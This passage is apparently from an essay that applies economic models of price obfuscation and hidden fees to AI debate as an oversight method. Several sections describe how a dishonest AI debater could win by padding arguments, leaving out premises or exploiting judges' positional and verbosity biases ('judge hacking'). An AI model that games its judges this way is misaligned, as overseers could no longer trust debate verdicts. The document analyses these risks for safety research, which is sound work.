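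Pricewatch originally ranked offers without counting shipping, and it became common for shops to list a module at $1 and add a $40 shipping fee at checkout. In response, Pricewatch capped the standard shipping fee at $11 and added a column for shipping costs. Many shops then charged exactly $11, and some left the column blank or gave a range. One shop warned that orders with standard shipping had low priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Other shops made the advertised price hard to find on their own sites, and in a few cases Ellison and Ellison never found it.

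Where comparison was easy, buyers were extremely sensitive to price. For low-quality modules of the type with the best data, Ellison and Ellison estimated a price elasticity of −24.9, meaning that a 1 percent price increase cut a website's sales by about 25 percent. The figures for the other three types ranged from −17.4 to −33.1. Most of this sensitivity came from a website's place on the Pricewatch list. Dropping from first to seventh reduced its sales of low-quality modules by 83 percent. Demand for better modules of the same type was much less sensitive to price, with elasticities of −6.7 for medium quality and −4.8 for high quality. The medium- and high-quality estimates for some of the other types were imprecise.

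They also tested whether buyers knew all the prices. The retailer's two websites sold identical products, so the price of a low-quality module should not affect which site a fully informed buyer of a better module chose. But buyers of medium- and high-quality modules favored whichever site ranked higher for low-quality ones, and that ranking mattered about as much as the price of the module they bought. Many had apparently used the list to find a site and had not compared much after that.

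The retailer's average markup was about 12 percent, though elasticities this high would normally imply 3 to 6 percent. Search costs don't explain the whole difference. A very low price on the basic module mostly attracts bargain hunters, who seldom upgrade. When one of the retailer's sites was first on the list for the larger modules, 63 percent of the modules it sold were low-quality, compared with 35 percent when it was tenth. This makes price cuts less attractive even if buyers correctly guess every price, and by Ellison and Ellison's estimates it could account for much of the extra markup. They couldn't measure how sensitive buyers would have been to price without obfuscation. So the study supports the claim that obfuscation persists even when searching is easy and that buyers stop searching early, but it doesn't show how much of the markup came from wasted time.

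### From prices to argument steps

None of these models covers AI debate. The obvious way to apply them is to treat checking one step of an argument like learning one price. A dishonest debater is then like a seller who makes its price slow to learn, and the debater adds steps so that the judge stops checking early.

Suppose again that the engineer sees a 50 percent chance that exactly one of the bridge argument's 200 steps is false, and will accept the argument unless a flaw turns up. A full check takes ten hours if there is no flaw and about five if there is one, so it takes seven and a half on average, and half the time it prevents a mistake. The check is therefore worth doing only if preventing a mistake is worth more than 15 hours of the engineer's time. If it is worth starting, it is worth finishing, because each step found to be true makes every remaining step slightly more likely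 to be the false one. Preventing an unsafe bridge is worth far more than 15 hours, but preventing a mistake in one of the thousands of verdicts that a training run might need may not be.

Suppose the engineer gets a tool that halves the time needed for each step. Checking the same argument in full would then be worthwhile for any mistake that would waste more than seven and a half hours. But if Alice responds by spreading her argument over 400 steps, the threshold goes back up to 15 hours. She doesn't have to plan this, because training will favour longer arguments if they win more often.

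Something similar may be starting in shopping. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes AI agents that search and compare products for consumers, while similar tools increasingly respond on behalf of sellers. It distinguishes between reducing the effort a check takes, for instance by automating a phone call to a restaurant, and making the check more informative, so that customers learn before the meal what they would otherwise learn only when the food arrived. In a debate, adding steps to an argument can cancel out the benefit of a tool that only speeds up reading, but it would be less effective against a tool that let the judge test many steps at once.

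The translation assumes that Alice can add steps with little effort, which is plausible for an AI system, and that the judge can't skip or condense them. It also assumes that the judge is willing to accept a long argument without checking all of it. If the judge rejects anything that takes more than ten hours to read, Alice faces the same limit as a seller whose customers stay at home. Convex costs matter less than they do in a market, because Alice controls the length of her whole argument, while a seller can't control how long a visit to its rival takes. She would benefit from convexity only if reading her argument left the judge too tired to study Bob's reply.

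The assumption that spending time leads to understanding is harder to justify. A shopper who spends an hour reading a bank's price list will know the price, but a judge may spend an hour on a step and still not know whether it is true. Wilson considered whether "search cost" could mean the mental effort of understanding a price, and found the idea unconvincing for that model. People can buy something without working out what it will cost them, and sellers can easily change how they present a price, so they can't commit to being confusing. It is also odd to assume that buyers who struggle to understand a price can effortlessly calculate the best strategy for the whole market. The same problems arise in debate. A judge can give a verdict without understanding the argument, a debater can write each new argument differently, and a judge who has trouble with step 137 is unlikely to have calculated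 exactly how much padding to expect. Alice also may not know which of her steps is false, whereas sellers know their own fees.

Extra steps help Alice only if they give the judge more work, and they add little if Bob can point to the false step. Making a 200-step argument a thousand times longer would overwhelm a judge who was checking alone, but under the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed, it raises what the judge has to read from 11 bits to only 21.

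## Second view: obfuscation exploits what people overlook

Some buyers never think about part of a product's cost, whereas a buyer who stops searching because it takes too long knows that there are more prices to find. Someone choosing an inkjet printer may compare printers in several shops and forget about the ink, which can cost ten times as much as the printer over the life of the machine. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) cites a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought their machine. Hewlett-Packard's website put the cost of printing more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

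The company could have put the figure on the first page at almost no cost. Gabaix and Laibson use the term "shrouded attribute" for a feature or fee that a seller hides even though disclosing it would cost little. They wanted to explain why a competitor doesn't advertise the truth and take the customers.

### Cheap rooms and expensive extras

Their model has a base good, such as a hotel room, and an add-on, such as parking or phone calls. Sophisticated buyers think about the add-on even when the hotel doesn't mention its price, and they correctly assume that a hidden price is as high as the hotel can make it. Naive buyers choose a hotel by its room price and think about the add-on only if somebody's advertising draws their attention to it. Otherwise they discover the price at the hotel, when it is too late to make other arrangements. A guest who plans ahead can avoid the add-on with some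 effort, for instance by taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking.

In a version of Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, a room costs $100 to supply and the add-ons cost nothing. Hotels can charge at most $20 for the add-ons, and avoiding them takes $5 worth of effort. Half the guests are naive, and the hotels compete until none makes a profit.

If the hotels hide the add-on price, they set it at $20. Only the naive half of the guests pay it, so it brings in $10 per guest on average, and competition pushes the room price down to $90. A naive guest pays $110 in total. A sophisticated guest pays $90 and spends $5 worth of effort, for a total of $95, which is less than the room costs the hotel.

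Now suppose a rival called Transparent tells everyone about the $20 charges and offers a room for $100 with free add-ons. The advertising costs nothing, and every guest understands it. A guest who has learned about the charges can pay $100 at Transparent, or pay $90 at the old hotel and avoid the add-ons for $5. The old hotel is $5 cheaper, so the guest stays there. To win this guest over, Transparent would have to charge less than $95 for a stay that costs $100 to provide. It could instead copy the old hotel's prices, but the guests it had educated would avoid its add-ons too, and it would lose $10 on each of them.

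Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Educating a naive guest saves the guest $15 but costs the hotel $20 in revenue, so no hotel wants to do it. Hotels can't get rid of their sophisticated guests either, because raising the room price to stop losing money on them would also drive away naive guests, who compare only room prices.

All this depends on there being enough naive guests to pay for the cheap rooms. If α is the naive share, hidden add-on charges lower the room price by $20α. An educated guest prefers the hotel with the hidden charges if this discount is worth more than the effort of avoiding them:

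20α > 5, or α > 1/4

In general, hiding can survive when α > *e*/*p̄*, where *e* is the avoidance effort and *p̄* is the highest price a firm can charge for the add-on. If only 10 percent of guests were naive, the add-ons would bring in an average of $2 per guest and the room would cost $98. A sophisticated guest would spend $98 on the room and $5 worth of effort avoiding the add-ons, for a total of $103. A rival could openly offer a room for $97 and add-ons for $5, attract both kinds of guest, and earn $2 on each. Hiding would end, and competition would lower the room price to $95, with everyone buying the add-ons for $5.

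Above the threshold, there may also be an equilibrium with open prices, because a hotel gains nothing by hiding a charge its rivals already advertise. But if advertising costs even a little and leaves enough guests naive, only the equilibrium with hidden prices remains.

Teaching some guests about the charges can make things worse for the others. If the naive share falls from 50 to 30 percent, the room price rises to $94 and the remaining naive guests pay $114 instead of $110. More guests also spend effort avoiding something that costs nothing to supply. Sarver (2024) adds in *Shrouded Attributes*, lecture slides on the model, that nobody believes they are naive, so everyone expects to benefit from the cheap rooms.

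The full-disclosure argument fails here because naive guests don't notice that anything is missing. If every guest were sophisticated, Gabaix and Laibson's hotels would disclose their prices.

### Deception that competition doesn't remove

The hotels in the example give back everything they collect in hidden charges by making their rooms cheaper. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets where firms can't give everything back, because the advertised price can't fall far enough. American mutual funds, for instance, can't offer discounts to new investors, because a 1940 law protects existing investors from having their shares diluted. So the entry charge can't go below zero, however much a fund earns from management fees that investors ignore.

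Suppose an account costs a bank $15 to run and is worth $18 to a customer. The bank can't advertise a price below zero, but it can charge a hidden fee of $25, which customers can't avoid. All customers are naive. Competing banks advertise the account as free and earn $10 on each customer, who would have been better off without it. If one bank revealed every bank's fees, customers would pay at most $18 in total. That bank could then serve the whole market, but would earn only $3 per customer.

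With three equal banks, each earns about $3.33 for every customer in the market by staying silent about the fees, and none wants to reveal them. Adding a fourth bank ends the deception in this case, because each would earn only $2.50 by staying silent. One of them reveals the fees, and competition brings the total price down to $15.

But if the account were worth only $12, no bank could make money by revealing the fees, because informed customers would pay less than the account costs to run. The deception would then survive however many banks competed. Adding sophisticated customers who see the fees wouldn't help, because they wouldn't buy the account.

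A better product can also discourage firms from revealing the hidden fee on a worse one. In the earlier example of the account worth $18, suppose that banks also openly sell an account worth $20 at its cost of $15. Naive customers still choose the $18 account because it looks free. If a bank explained the hidden fee, they would switch to the better account, on which competition leaves no profit. The bank would have to sell the worse account for less than $13 to keep them. So even with many competitors, no bank has a reason to explain the fee. Heidhues and colleagues use this argument to explain how actively managed funds with high fees can exist alongside cheap index funds. They recognise an exception for a firm with enough market power in the better product to profit from the customers it educates.

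### Evidence from shops and websites

These models assume that many people overlook costs they could easily take into account. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested this in a Northern California supermarket where shelf prices left out the 7.375 percent sales tax added at the till. For three weeks in early 2006, they put extra tags showing the price with tax on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same shop and of toiletries in two similar shops nearby.

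The tags cut the quantity sold by about 8 percent, although they didn't change what anyone paid. Chetty and colleagues used their estimate of how strongly shoppers respond to prices to calculate that a 10 percent sales tax normally reduces demand only as much as a 3.5 percent price increase. Shoppers knew about the tax but didn't think about it when choosing. In a survey, the median shopper correctly identified whether the tax applied for seven out of eight products.

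Hundreds of new tags might have put shoppers off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. In their basic estimate, beer consumption fell by 0.87 percent when the excise tax, which is part of the shelf price, raised the price by 1 percent. It fell by only 0.20 percent when the sales tax raised the price by the same amount. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, found a similar underreaction to sales taxes among 2,998 online shoppers.

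These studies are good evidence that people overlook costs, but they reveal little about sellers' motives because a shop doesn't keep the sales tax. The ticket marketplace StubHub did keep its fees, which were about 15 percent of the ticket price. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that StubHub ran on several million users in August 2015. Half saw prices with fees included from the start, and half saw the fees only at checkout.

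Users who saw the fees late spent about 21 percent more. They were 14 percent more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent about 5 percent more on average, partly because they chose better seats. Many turned back when the fee appeared, and users in this group were 45 percent less likely than the other group to complete a purchase once they reached the checkout. But so many more of them had picked out a ticket that total sales still rose. StubHub then began showing fees late to all its users.

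The experiment shows that hiding a fee can raise revenue, but it doesn't test Gabaix and Laibson's explanation of why rivals don't tell buyers about hidden fees. StubHub's fee was unavoidable, so an educated buyer couldn't take the cheap ticket and skip the fee. Buyers also saw the full price before paying, unlike the naive hotel guests. Some must have completed the purchase because they had become attached to a ticket or didn't want to start again. The size of the effect probably depends on the market. Blake and colleagues discuss a study of a German cinema chain's website, where disclosing a surcharge for 3D films late in the purchase led more people to start buying but also more to drop out, leaving overall demand unchanged.

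*Unshrouding*, by Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues, tests more directly whether firms lose by drawing attention to an add-on. The experiment, run with a Turkish bank, involved 108,000 customers who had not recently overdrawn their accounts. Some text messages offered half off the 60 percent annual interest rate on overdrafts, while others mentioned that overdrafts were available but not what they cost. Customers offered the discount were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than those whose messages left out the price, against a baseline of 31 percent. Messages that mentioned overdrafts without a price increased overdraft use by 0.9 percentage points compared with messages that didn't mention overdrafts.

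A discount should make a product less popular only if the offer reminds people that the product is expensive. The result supports the claim that a bank has little reason to advertise even a reduced overdraft price. However, the experiment covered one bank's existing customers and did not test offers from a rival trying to win them over.

### Why buyers may not learn

One objection is that people who have paid a hidden fee will expect it next time. Gabaix and Laibson accept that learning makes hiding harder to sustain. In an extension of their model, naive buyers pay for the add-on several times before they become sophisticated. Suppose each hotel guest faces the $20 charge ten times. If naive guests become sophisticated after paying it five times, hiding lasts when more than half of all guests start out naive, compared with more than a quarter when there is no learning. If they need to pay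 it only twice, the condition for hiding to last isn't met even if every guest starts out naive.

They reply that new naive buyers keep entering the market, experienced buyers forget or become distracted, and firms invent new charges. They expect a particular fee to start out hidden and expensive, then become cheaper and more visible as people learn about it, though the firm may have added another in the meantime.

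The evidence is consistent with people learning slowly and incompletely. At StubHub, showing fees late in the purchase raised spending by about 22 percent among new users and by 15 percent among those who had visited at least ten times. Those frequent visitors may have differed in other ways, such as income, so experience may not explain the whole gap. In Turkey, the effects of the messages faded soon after the bank stopped sending them. Chetty and colleagues found that even after three years, beer drinkers still responded much less to sales taxes than to excise taxes.

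### Premises a judge doesn't think to ask about

A similar problem arises in debate when an argument leaves out something the judge needs to know, though Gabaix and Laibson did not apply their model there. Suppose all 200 steps of Alice's bridge argument are true, but they prove the bridge safe only in winds below 60 miles an hour, and Alice doesn't mention wind. A judge who never thinks about wind will accept the argument, just as a naive guest books the $90 room.

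The omission works only as long as nobody asks about it. If the judge asks what wind speed the design can withstand, Alice can give the true figure, which the judge can compare with local weather records. If she refuses to answer, the judge can assume the worst. If she lies, she has made a specific claim that Bob can challenge. Bob wins if the judge rejects her argument, so he has more reason to raise the question than a rival hotel has to educate guests.

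Asking people about a cost can change their behaviour even when the question conveys almost no information. In *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, Stango and Zinman (2011) studied members of an American research panel who took online surveys about household finances. Some surveys included a few questions about overdrafts but said nothing about respondents' own account terms. In the month they took such a survey, people were 3.7 percentage points less likely to pay an overdraft fee, from a base of 30 percent. The researchers did not assign the surveys at random, but panel members didn't know the topics when they decided to take part.

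Gabaix and Laibson suggest a similar remedy for mutual funds, a warning label telling investors that if the marketing materials leave out the fees, "do not forget to ask about them". A judge could also use a list of questions, but someone has to know which questions to include. A layperson may not think of wind, though an engineer probably will. Asking Alice whether she has left anything out is less useful, because every argument leaves out countless facts, most of them irrelevant. A judge who assumed the worst about all of them would never accept an argument.

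This explanation fits much less well when Alice states every step and step 137 is false. The judge can see the step and may know that long arguments often contain mistakes. If the judge asks whether step 137 is true, Alice says yes, and she may believe it, so unlike a hotel with a hidden charge, she may have nothing to disclose. A sophisticated hotel guest can spend $5 to avoid a $20 charge and still keep the room, but a sophisticated judge who rejects the argument to be safe loses its conclusion too.

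People can overlook what is visible. Gabaix and Laibson describe a variant of their model in which everyone can see the add-on price but naive buyers don't think about it, and hiding persists under the same condition. The supermarket's shoppers behaved much like these buyers. A judge could likewise read "assuming still air" in step 40 and not consider what it means for a bridge. Bob could fix that by pointing to the words, because the judge already knows that the wind blows.

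## Third view: obfuscation prevents comparison

A buyer can know about every fee and still be unable to tell which offer is cheaper. *Price Competition with Consumer Confusion* (Chioveanu and Zhou, 2013) gives the example of two airlines' charges for paying by card. Wizz charged £4 per passenger, while Virgin Atlantic charged 1.3 percent of the booking. For someone travelling alone, Virgin's charge is lower on bookings below about £308. Both charges are disclosed and quick to read, but a buyer who doesn't do the sum has to choose in some other way. Sellers can exploit this in how they present their prices.

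### Judging a bank by one fee

*Competition over agents with boundedly rational expectations* (Spiegler, 2006) models customers who choose between complicated offers by comparing a single part of each. Suppose every service a bank offers is worth $10 to a customer and costs the bank nothing. Customers have little idea which services they will need, so each picks one at random, looks up its fee at every bank, and joins the bank with the lowest. The customer then uses many different services and pays the bank's average fee, whereas buyers in the search models pay the price they found.

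If each bank charged the same fee for everything, customers could learn all of a bank's fees by checking one, and competition would push fees down to zero. Banks therefore gain by varying their fees. Suppose two banks have fees spread evenly between $0 and $10, and a third charges $5 for everything. The third bank attracts a customer only if both rivals charge more than $5 for the service that customer checks, so it gets a quarter of the market. If it makes half its services free and charges $10 for the rest, its average fee is still $5, but it now attracts the half of customers who check a free service, so its profit doubles.

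With only one rival, the same trick gains nothing, because a bank charging $5 for everything would attract half the customers anyway. Extra competitors are what make moderate fees a poor way to attract customers. Spiegler worked out what happens in equilibrium when *n* banks compete and may even pay customers to use some services. If each service is worth 1, the share of a bank's services that cost *p* or less is:

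F(*p*) = 1 − (2(1 − *p*)/*n*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), for *p* between 1 − *n*/2 and 1

With two banks, fees in the example are spread evenly from $0 to $10. With three, they range from −$5 to $10. About 18 percent of services then have a negative fee, but the share costing more than $7.50 rises from 25 to 41 percent. The average fee stays at $5 no matter how many banks are added.

To see why, consider a bank that makes a share α of its services free and charges $10 for the rest. Nobody who checks a $10 service will join, so the number of customers is proportional to α, and each pays $10(1 − α) on average. Profit is proportional to α(1 − α), which is highest when α is one half. More rivals reduce the number of customers at any given α but don't change the best α. Spiegler showed that a bank's more elaborate equilibrium fees must have the same average as this simple scheme.

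A similar pattern appears if banks can't charge less than zero. With three banks, each makes about 38 percent of its services free. With six, each makes nearly half of them free and charges about $9 or more for the others. The free services attract customers who will pay $10 for something else, although free services usually look like a sign of fierce competition.

Customers can even do worse than if they had stayed away from the banks. Suppose they belong to a credit union and know it charges $2 for every service. Five banks open nearby, and each makes half its services free and charges $10 for the other half. A customer stays with the credit union only if the service they check costs $10 at all five banks, which happens about 3 percent of the time. Everyone else switches to a bank and pays an average of $5 per service instead of $2.

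Checking more fees helps customers, but only partly. Spiegler showed that if customers averaged ten randomly chosen fees from each bank, the banks would still keep at least 3.5 percent of the value of their services. If customers all check the same important item, such as the main interest rate, banks compete hard on that item and can overcharge for whatever customers ignore.

### Prices in different formats

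Spiegler's customers can compare any two fees but don't look at enough of them. In *Price Competition Under Limited Comparability* (Piccione and Spiegler, 2012), each seller has a single price, but buyers can't always compare it with the other seller's. Two sellers offer the same product, and each chooses a price and a way of presenting it, called a price format. The buyer starts with one seller, perhaps because of an earlier purchase, and switches only after finding that the other is cheaper. If the formats make comparison impossible, the buyer stays with the first seller. Piccione and Spiegler cite a European Commission report that only 9 percent of consumers had switched their current account in two years, partly because offers were hard to compare.

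They represent the formats as a graph. Each point is a format, and each link carries the probability that a buyer can compare the two formats it joins. Suppose the formats are dollars and pounds, and the buyer doesn't know the exchange rate. A seller who picks a currency by tossing a coin will match the other seller half the time, whatever the other does. For a product worth $100 that costs nothing to make, sellers in equilibrium charge between $33 and $100, and buyers pay $50 on average. With five currencies and no known exchange rates, the average rises to $80. If buyers could compare one format with every other, sellers would all use it and the price would fall to zero, the cost of production.

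A cheap seller wants buyers to compare prices, and an expensive one doesn't. Piccione and Spiegler liken this to hide and seek. If sellers can list prices in dollars or pounds, neither currency hides a price better than the other, so sellers choose their currency independently of their price. But if some formats are generally harder to compare than others, expensive sellers use those and cheap sellers use the easier ones. In that case, making some formats easier to compare can raise prices.

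For example, suppose phone companies can quote a monthly price, a yearly price, or any of four complicated tariffs. Everyone can compare two prices in the same format. Half of buyers can compare a monthly price with a yearly one, and half can compare either of these with a complicated tariff. Nobody can compare two different complicated tariffs. By Piccione and Spiegler's formulas, companies use a complicated tariff half the time, and buyers pay $62.50 on average for a service worth $100.

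Now suppose a regulator requires all plain prices to be monthly. If companies kept their offers the same, buyers would be at least as well off as before. But if a company with a middling price uses the plain format, every buyer can now compare it with a cheaper rival that does the same. Companies therefore use complicated tariffs two thirds of the time instead of half. Two complicated tariffs are the hardest pair to compare, so a company charging $100 faces a comparison only 33 percent of the time, down from 37.5 percent. The average price rises to $66.67.

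The regulator would do better to help buyers translate complicated tariffs into plain prices. If 60 percent of buyers could do this instead of 50 percent, and the two plain formats remained, the average price would fall to $50.50. Greater comparability always lowers prices if it leads to what Piccione and Spiegler call "weighted regularity". This property holds in the dollars and pounds example, and it means that a seller can mix its formats so that the chance of a comparison doesn't depend on the other seller's choice of format.

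### More sellers, more confusion

Chioveanu and Zhou distinguish two ways sellers can confuse buyers. They can use different price formats, as when one grocer prices apples by the piece and another by the kilogram. Or they can use the same complicated format, as when two mortgage lenders each quote an interest rate and a separate fee. Buyers who can't compare the offers choose at random. If two sellers use the same simple format, either can gain by switching to a different one and confusing buyers. If they use different formats, either can gain by copying the other's format and charging slightly less. So they keep changing their formats and prices, and both make a profit even though their products are identical.

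When there are only two formats, a third seller has to use the same one as another seller. Using different formats becomes less effective at preventing comparison as the market grows, so sellers rely more on the complicated format. In a large market, nearly all of them use it, and total profits stay above a fixed positive level however many sellers there are. Adding competitors can therefore raise profits and leave buyers worse off.

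Carlin reached a related conclusion in a 2009 model (summarised in Piccione and Spiegler, and in Ellison and Wolitzky). Each seller chooses a price and a level of complexity, and the more complex the offers are in total, the fewer buyers can identify the cheapest. In the earlier market with two sellers and 300 buyers, a seller charging $100 sells only to its own 100 costly searchers and earns $10,000. If it makes its offer so complicated that 20 of the 100 buyers who compare both prices give up and choose at random, it gains ten of them and earns $11,000. The other ten buy from the rival. In Carlin's model, one seller's complexity makes the whole market harder to understand, whereas in Ellison and Wolitzky's, a seller's delays affect only the people who visit it.

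Carlin also found that complexity increases with the number of sellers, and that prices may rise as a result. Such results depend on how confusion builds up. In *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2019), sellers in large markets almost always choose high complexity. Total profits approach their highest level if the first complicated offers cause most of the confusion, and their lowest if each additional one confuses more people than the last. Spiegler (2016) reviewed models of this type in *Choice Complexity and Market Competition* and concluded that growing obfuscation offsets part of what buyers gain from competition.

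Laboratory experiments support the assumption that complicated offers lead to mistakes. Economists including Kalayci and Potters (2011), whom Chioveanu and Zhou cite, found that buyers can become confused and choose badly when products have more attributes or prices have more parts. Shubatt and Yang measured how hard it was to compare pairs of options, including gambles and payments at different dates. Their measures predicted when people would choose wrongly, choose inconsistently, or feel unsure of their choice.

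Evidence on how sellers behave is less direct. Chioveanu and Zhou cite Hortaçsu and Syverson's study of S&P 500 index funds, whose average price rose between 1995 and 1999 as the market became less concentrated. This fits their model, but an influx of inexperienced investors could have had the same effect. They also cite Woodward and Hall's finding that American mortgages with the arrangement fee included in the interest rate were on average better deals than those with separate fees. The model predicts this when a complicated format confuses more people than a mixture of formats does.

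### Two arguments in different terms

None of these economists applied their models to AI debate, but a judge can face a similar problem there. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe because it can carry 2.1 times the expected load. Bob argues that it is unsafe because three of the 40 bridges with the same type of joint developed cracks within ten years. Both statements are true and the judge understands them, but one is about strength and the other is about past failures, and the judge may not know how to weigh them.

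In this comparison, a format is the set of terms in which a debater makes a case, and the strength of the case takes the place of the price. Let *v* be the chance that the judge can compare the two cases, and suppose the judge always decides correctly when a comparison is possible. Otherwise, the judge tosses a coin, like Chioveanu and Zhou's confused buyers. The dishonest debater then wins this share of debates:

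(1 − *v*)/2

The most expensive seller in the dollars-and-pounds example gets the same share of the market. A dishonest debater who would lose every debate if the judge could always compare the cases wins 25 percent of them if the judge can compare only half the time, and 45 percent if the judge can compare one time in ten. When the cases can't be compared, a judge might stick with an initial opinion instead of tossing a coin, as Piccione and Spiegler's buyers do. The dishonest debater then wins every such debate in which that opinion was wrong.

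If the judge can compare the cases only one time in ten and guesses at random otherwise, the honest debater wins 55 percent of the time, so training still rewards honesty on average. But the reward is weak, and it would take nearly 400 debates to tell a 55 percent success rate from a coin toss with the usual 95 percent confidence.

Debaters also have an advantage over sellers, because they take turns. In Piccione and Spiegler's model, an honest seller has to guess which currency the other will use. Bob can hear Alice's case and answer in the same terms, for instance by calculating how much load the bridge could carry with a cracked joint. If he shows that this is less than the expected load, the judge no longer has to weigh strength against past failures. Alice may then change the terms again, so the number of rounds and who speaks last both matter. Some considerations may also have no common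 measure.

Translation doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because Bob doesn't know which step to translate, and the false step may use the same terms as the others.

Spiegler's sampling model describes a different mistake that a judge could make with the bridge argument. A careful engineer who checks one of the 200 steps and finds it true should raise their confidence in the argument only from 50 percent to 50.1 percent. Spiegler's customers would treat that step as representative of the rest and accept the argument. Psychologists call this habit belief in the law of small numbers.

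### When the judge's guesses lean one way

A judge who can't compare two arguments may favor the more confident debater, the longer argument, or whoever spoke last, rather than choosing at random. A debater can learn to exploit any of these systematic errors to win the judge's approval without being right, which researchers call judge hacking. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

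Let *b* be the share of undecided debates in which the judge's habit favors the dishonest side. That side then wins (1 − *v*)*b* of all debates, which is more than half when:

*b* > 1/(2(1 − *v*))

If the judge can compare the arguments in 40 percent of debates, training would reward dishonesty only if the habit favors it in more than 83 percent of the rest. If the judge can compare them in only 10 percent, 56 percent is enough. Past these thresholds, running more debates would reinforce the dishonesty.

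AI judges do seem to endorse wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, endorsing wrong answers accounted for at least 70 percent of judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats they examined. Part of this imbalance may reflect how many of the proposed answers were wrong, since a judge can't endorse a wrong answer unless a model proposes one. Errors were also more evenly split for one pairing of weaker models.

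*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured some of these habits using LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32 percent of the time when the two answers swapped places, while several larger MiniMax models did so 12 to 15 percent of the time. On a measure of bias from padding an answer with harmless filler, the small model scored 0.547 and the MiniMax models about 0.13. Stronger judges were less biased, but a debater could still gain by adding words.

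A jury can cancel out errors only if its members make different ones. If three jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 65 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one juror. If a debater has found a weakness that makes each juror right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of three independent jurors is right only about 35 percent of the time.

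AI jurors tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors drawn from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula for averaging correlated votes, seven jurors with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all the jurors received the same prompt.

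People may gain more than AI models from sitting on a jury. In the experiments with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. None of the jury procedures significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges, even as the groups grew. When similar judges deliberated together, minorities that started with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse groups, the opposite happened. This gives some support to using diverse juries, but the debaters had not trained against the jurors they were trying to persuade.

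### Do the models assume too much?

An obvious objection is that these models assume that buyers are confused. Spiegler's customers never think to check a second fee, and Piccione and Spiegler's buyers never look up the exchange rate, however much money it would save them. Chioveanu and Zhou's buyers don't learn to avoid a complicated format even if it always comes with higher prices. An economist might prefer to assume that buyers are rational but poorly informed, and see whether obfuscation still appears.

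Spiegler tried this with his own model, supposing that customers are rational and see only one fee at each bank. Every bank charges $5 on average in equilibrium, so joining the one with the lowest visible fee is as good as any other choice, and the original outcome can still occur. But so can many others, including one in which every bank charges $10 for everything. The version with the credit union no longer works, because rational customers wouldn't leave it for banks that cost more on average. Spiegler adds that even if a rational model produced the same behavior, it would lead to different conclusions about whether customers are harmed.

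He returned to the objection in *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?* (Spiegler, 2011). He argued that models explaining apparent mistakes as rational choices tend to bring unwarranted "extra baggage", and that economists who use them to dismiss models of limited rationality should face a heavier burden of proof.

Piccione and Spiegler also defend their assumption in another way. They take buyers' ability to compare formats as given, much as economists take buyers' tastes as given. Buyers may well decide whether a conversion rate is worth learning, but they decide with many purchases in mind, so what any two sellers do will hardly affect the decision. Piccione and Spiegler acknowledge that buyers might eventually leave sellers whose formats are opaque, and they think a worthwhile next step would be a model in which buyers choose what to learn.

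These replies show that a rational model is not automatically better, but experiments are needed to show whether people really judge a bank by one fee.

Treating the procedure as given is harder to justify for an AI judge in one respect, because its designers can change its instructions or train it to convert one kind of evidence into another. That skill is also more useful to a judge that decides thousands of debates than to a shopper who buys one mortgage. But if the designers leave the judge unchanged during a training run, its procedure is as fixed as Spiegler assumes his customers' procedures are, and the debaters have thousands of attempts to discover it.

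## Fourth view: some flaws are computationally out of reach

In the first three views, the seller knows the price and a patient buyer could find it. Alice, however, may not know which step of her own argument is false. The bridge argument is short enough to check in full, but other flaws would take even the fastest computers longer to find than anyone could wait.

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012, first presented in 2010) studies this kind of difficulty in markets. Its simplest example is a contract that contains a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying two others, so they can easily price the contract. The buyer can read the whole contract and still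 not know what to pay, because nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time.

### Bad mortgages in a few bundles

Nobody sells contracts like that, so Arora and colleagues looked for the same effect in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans and pay investors from the repayments. In a shorter article with the same title, they describe a bank with 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million unless the borrower defaults, which happens 10 percent of the time. If defaults are independent, the chance of more than 20 defaults is below one in a thousand. The bank can therefore sell a very safe claim to the first $80 million and keep the rest. The buyer doesn't need to know which mortgages are lemons, meaning bad ones that look like the others.

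This works well for a single CDO. But a large bank sells many, and it can choose which mortgages go into each.

Suppose a bank's mortgages fall into 1,000 classes, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. The bank creates 1,000 CDOs, each containing one mortgage from each of 100 classes. A good mortgage pays $1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise. But 40 of the classes are lemons, whose mortgages never pay, and only the bank knows which. Each CDO pays its buyer $35,000 if at most 65 of its mortgages default. If more default, it pays nothing, and the bank keeps whatever the other mortgages bring in.

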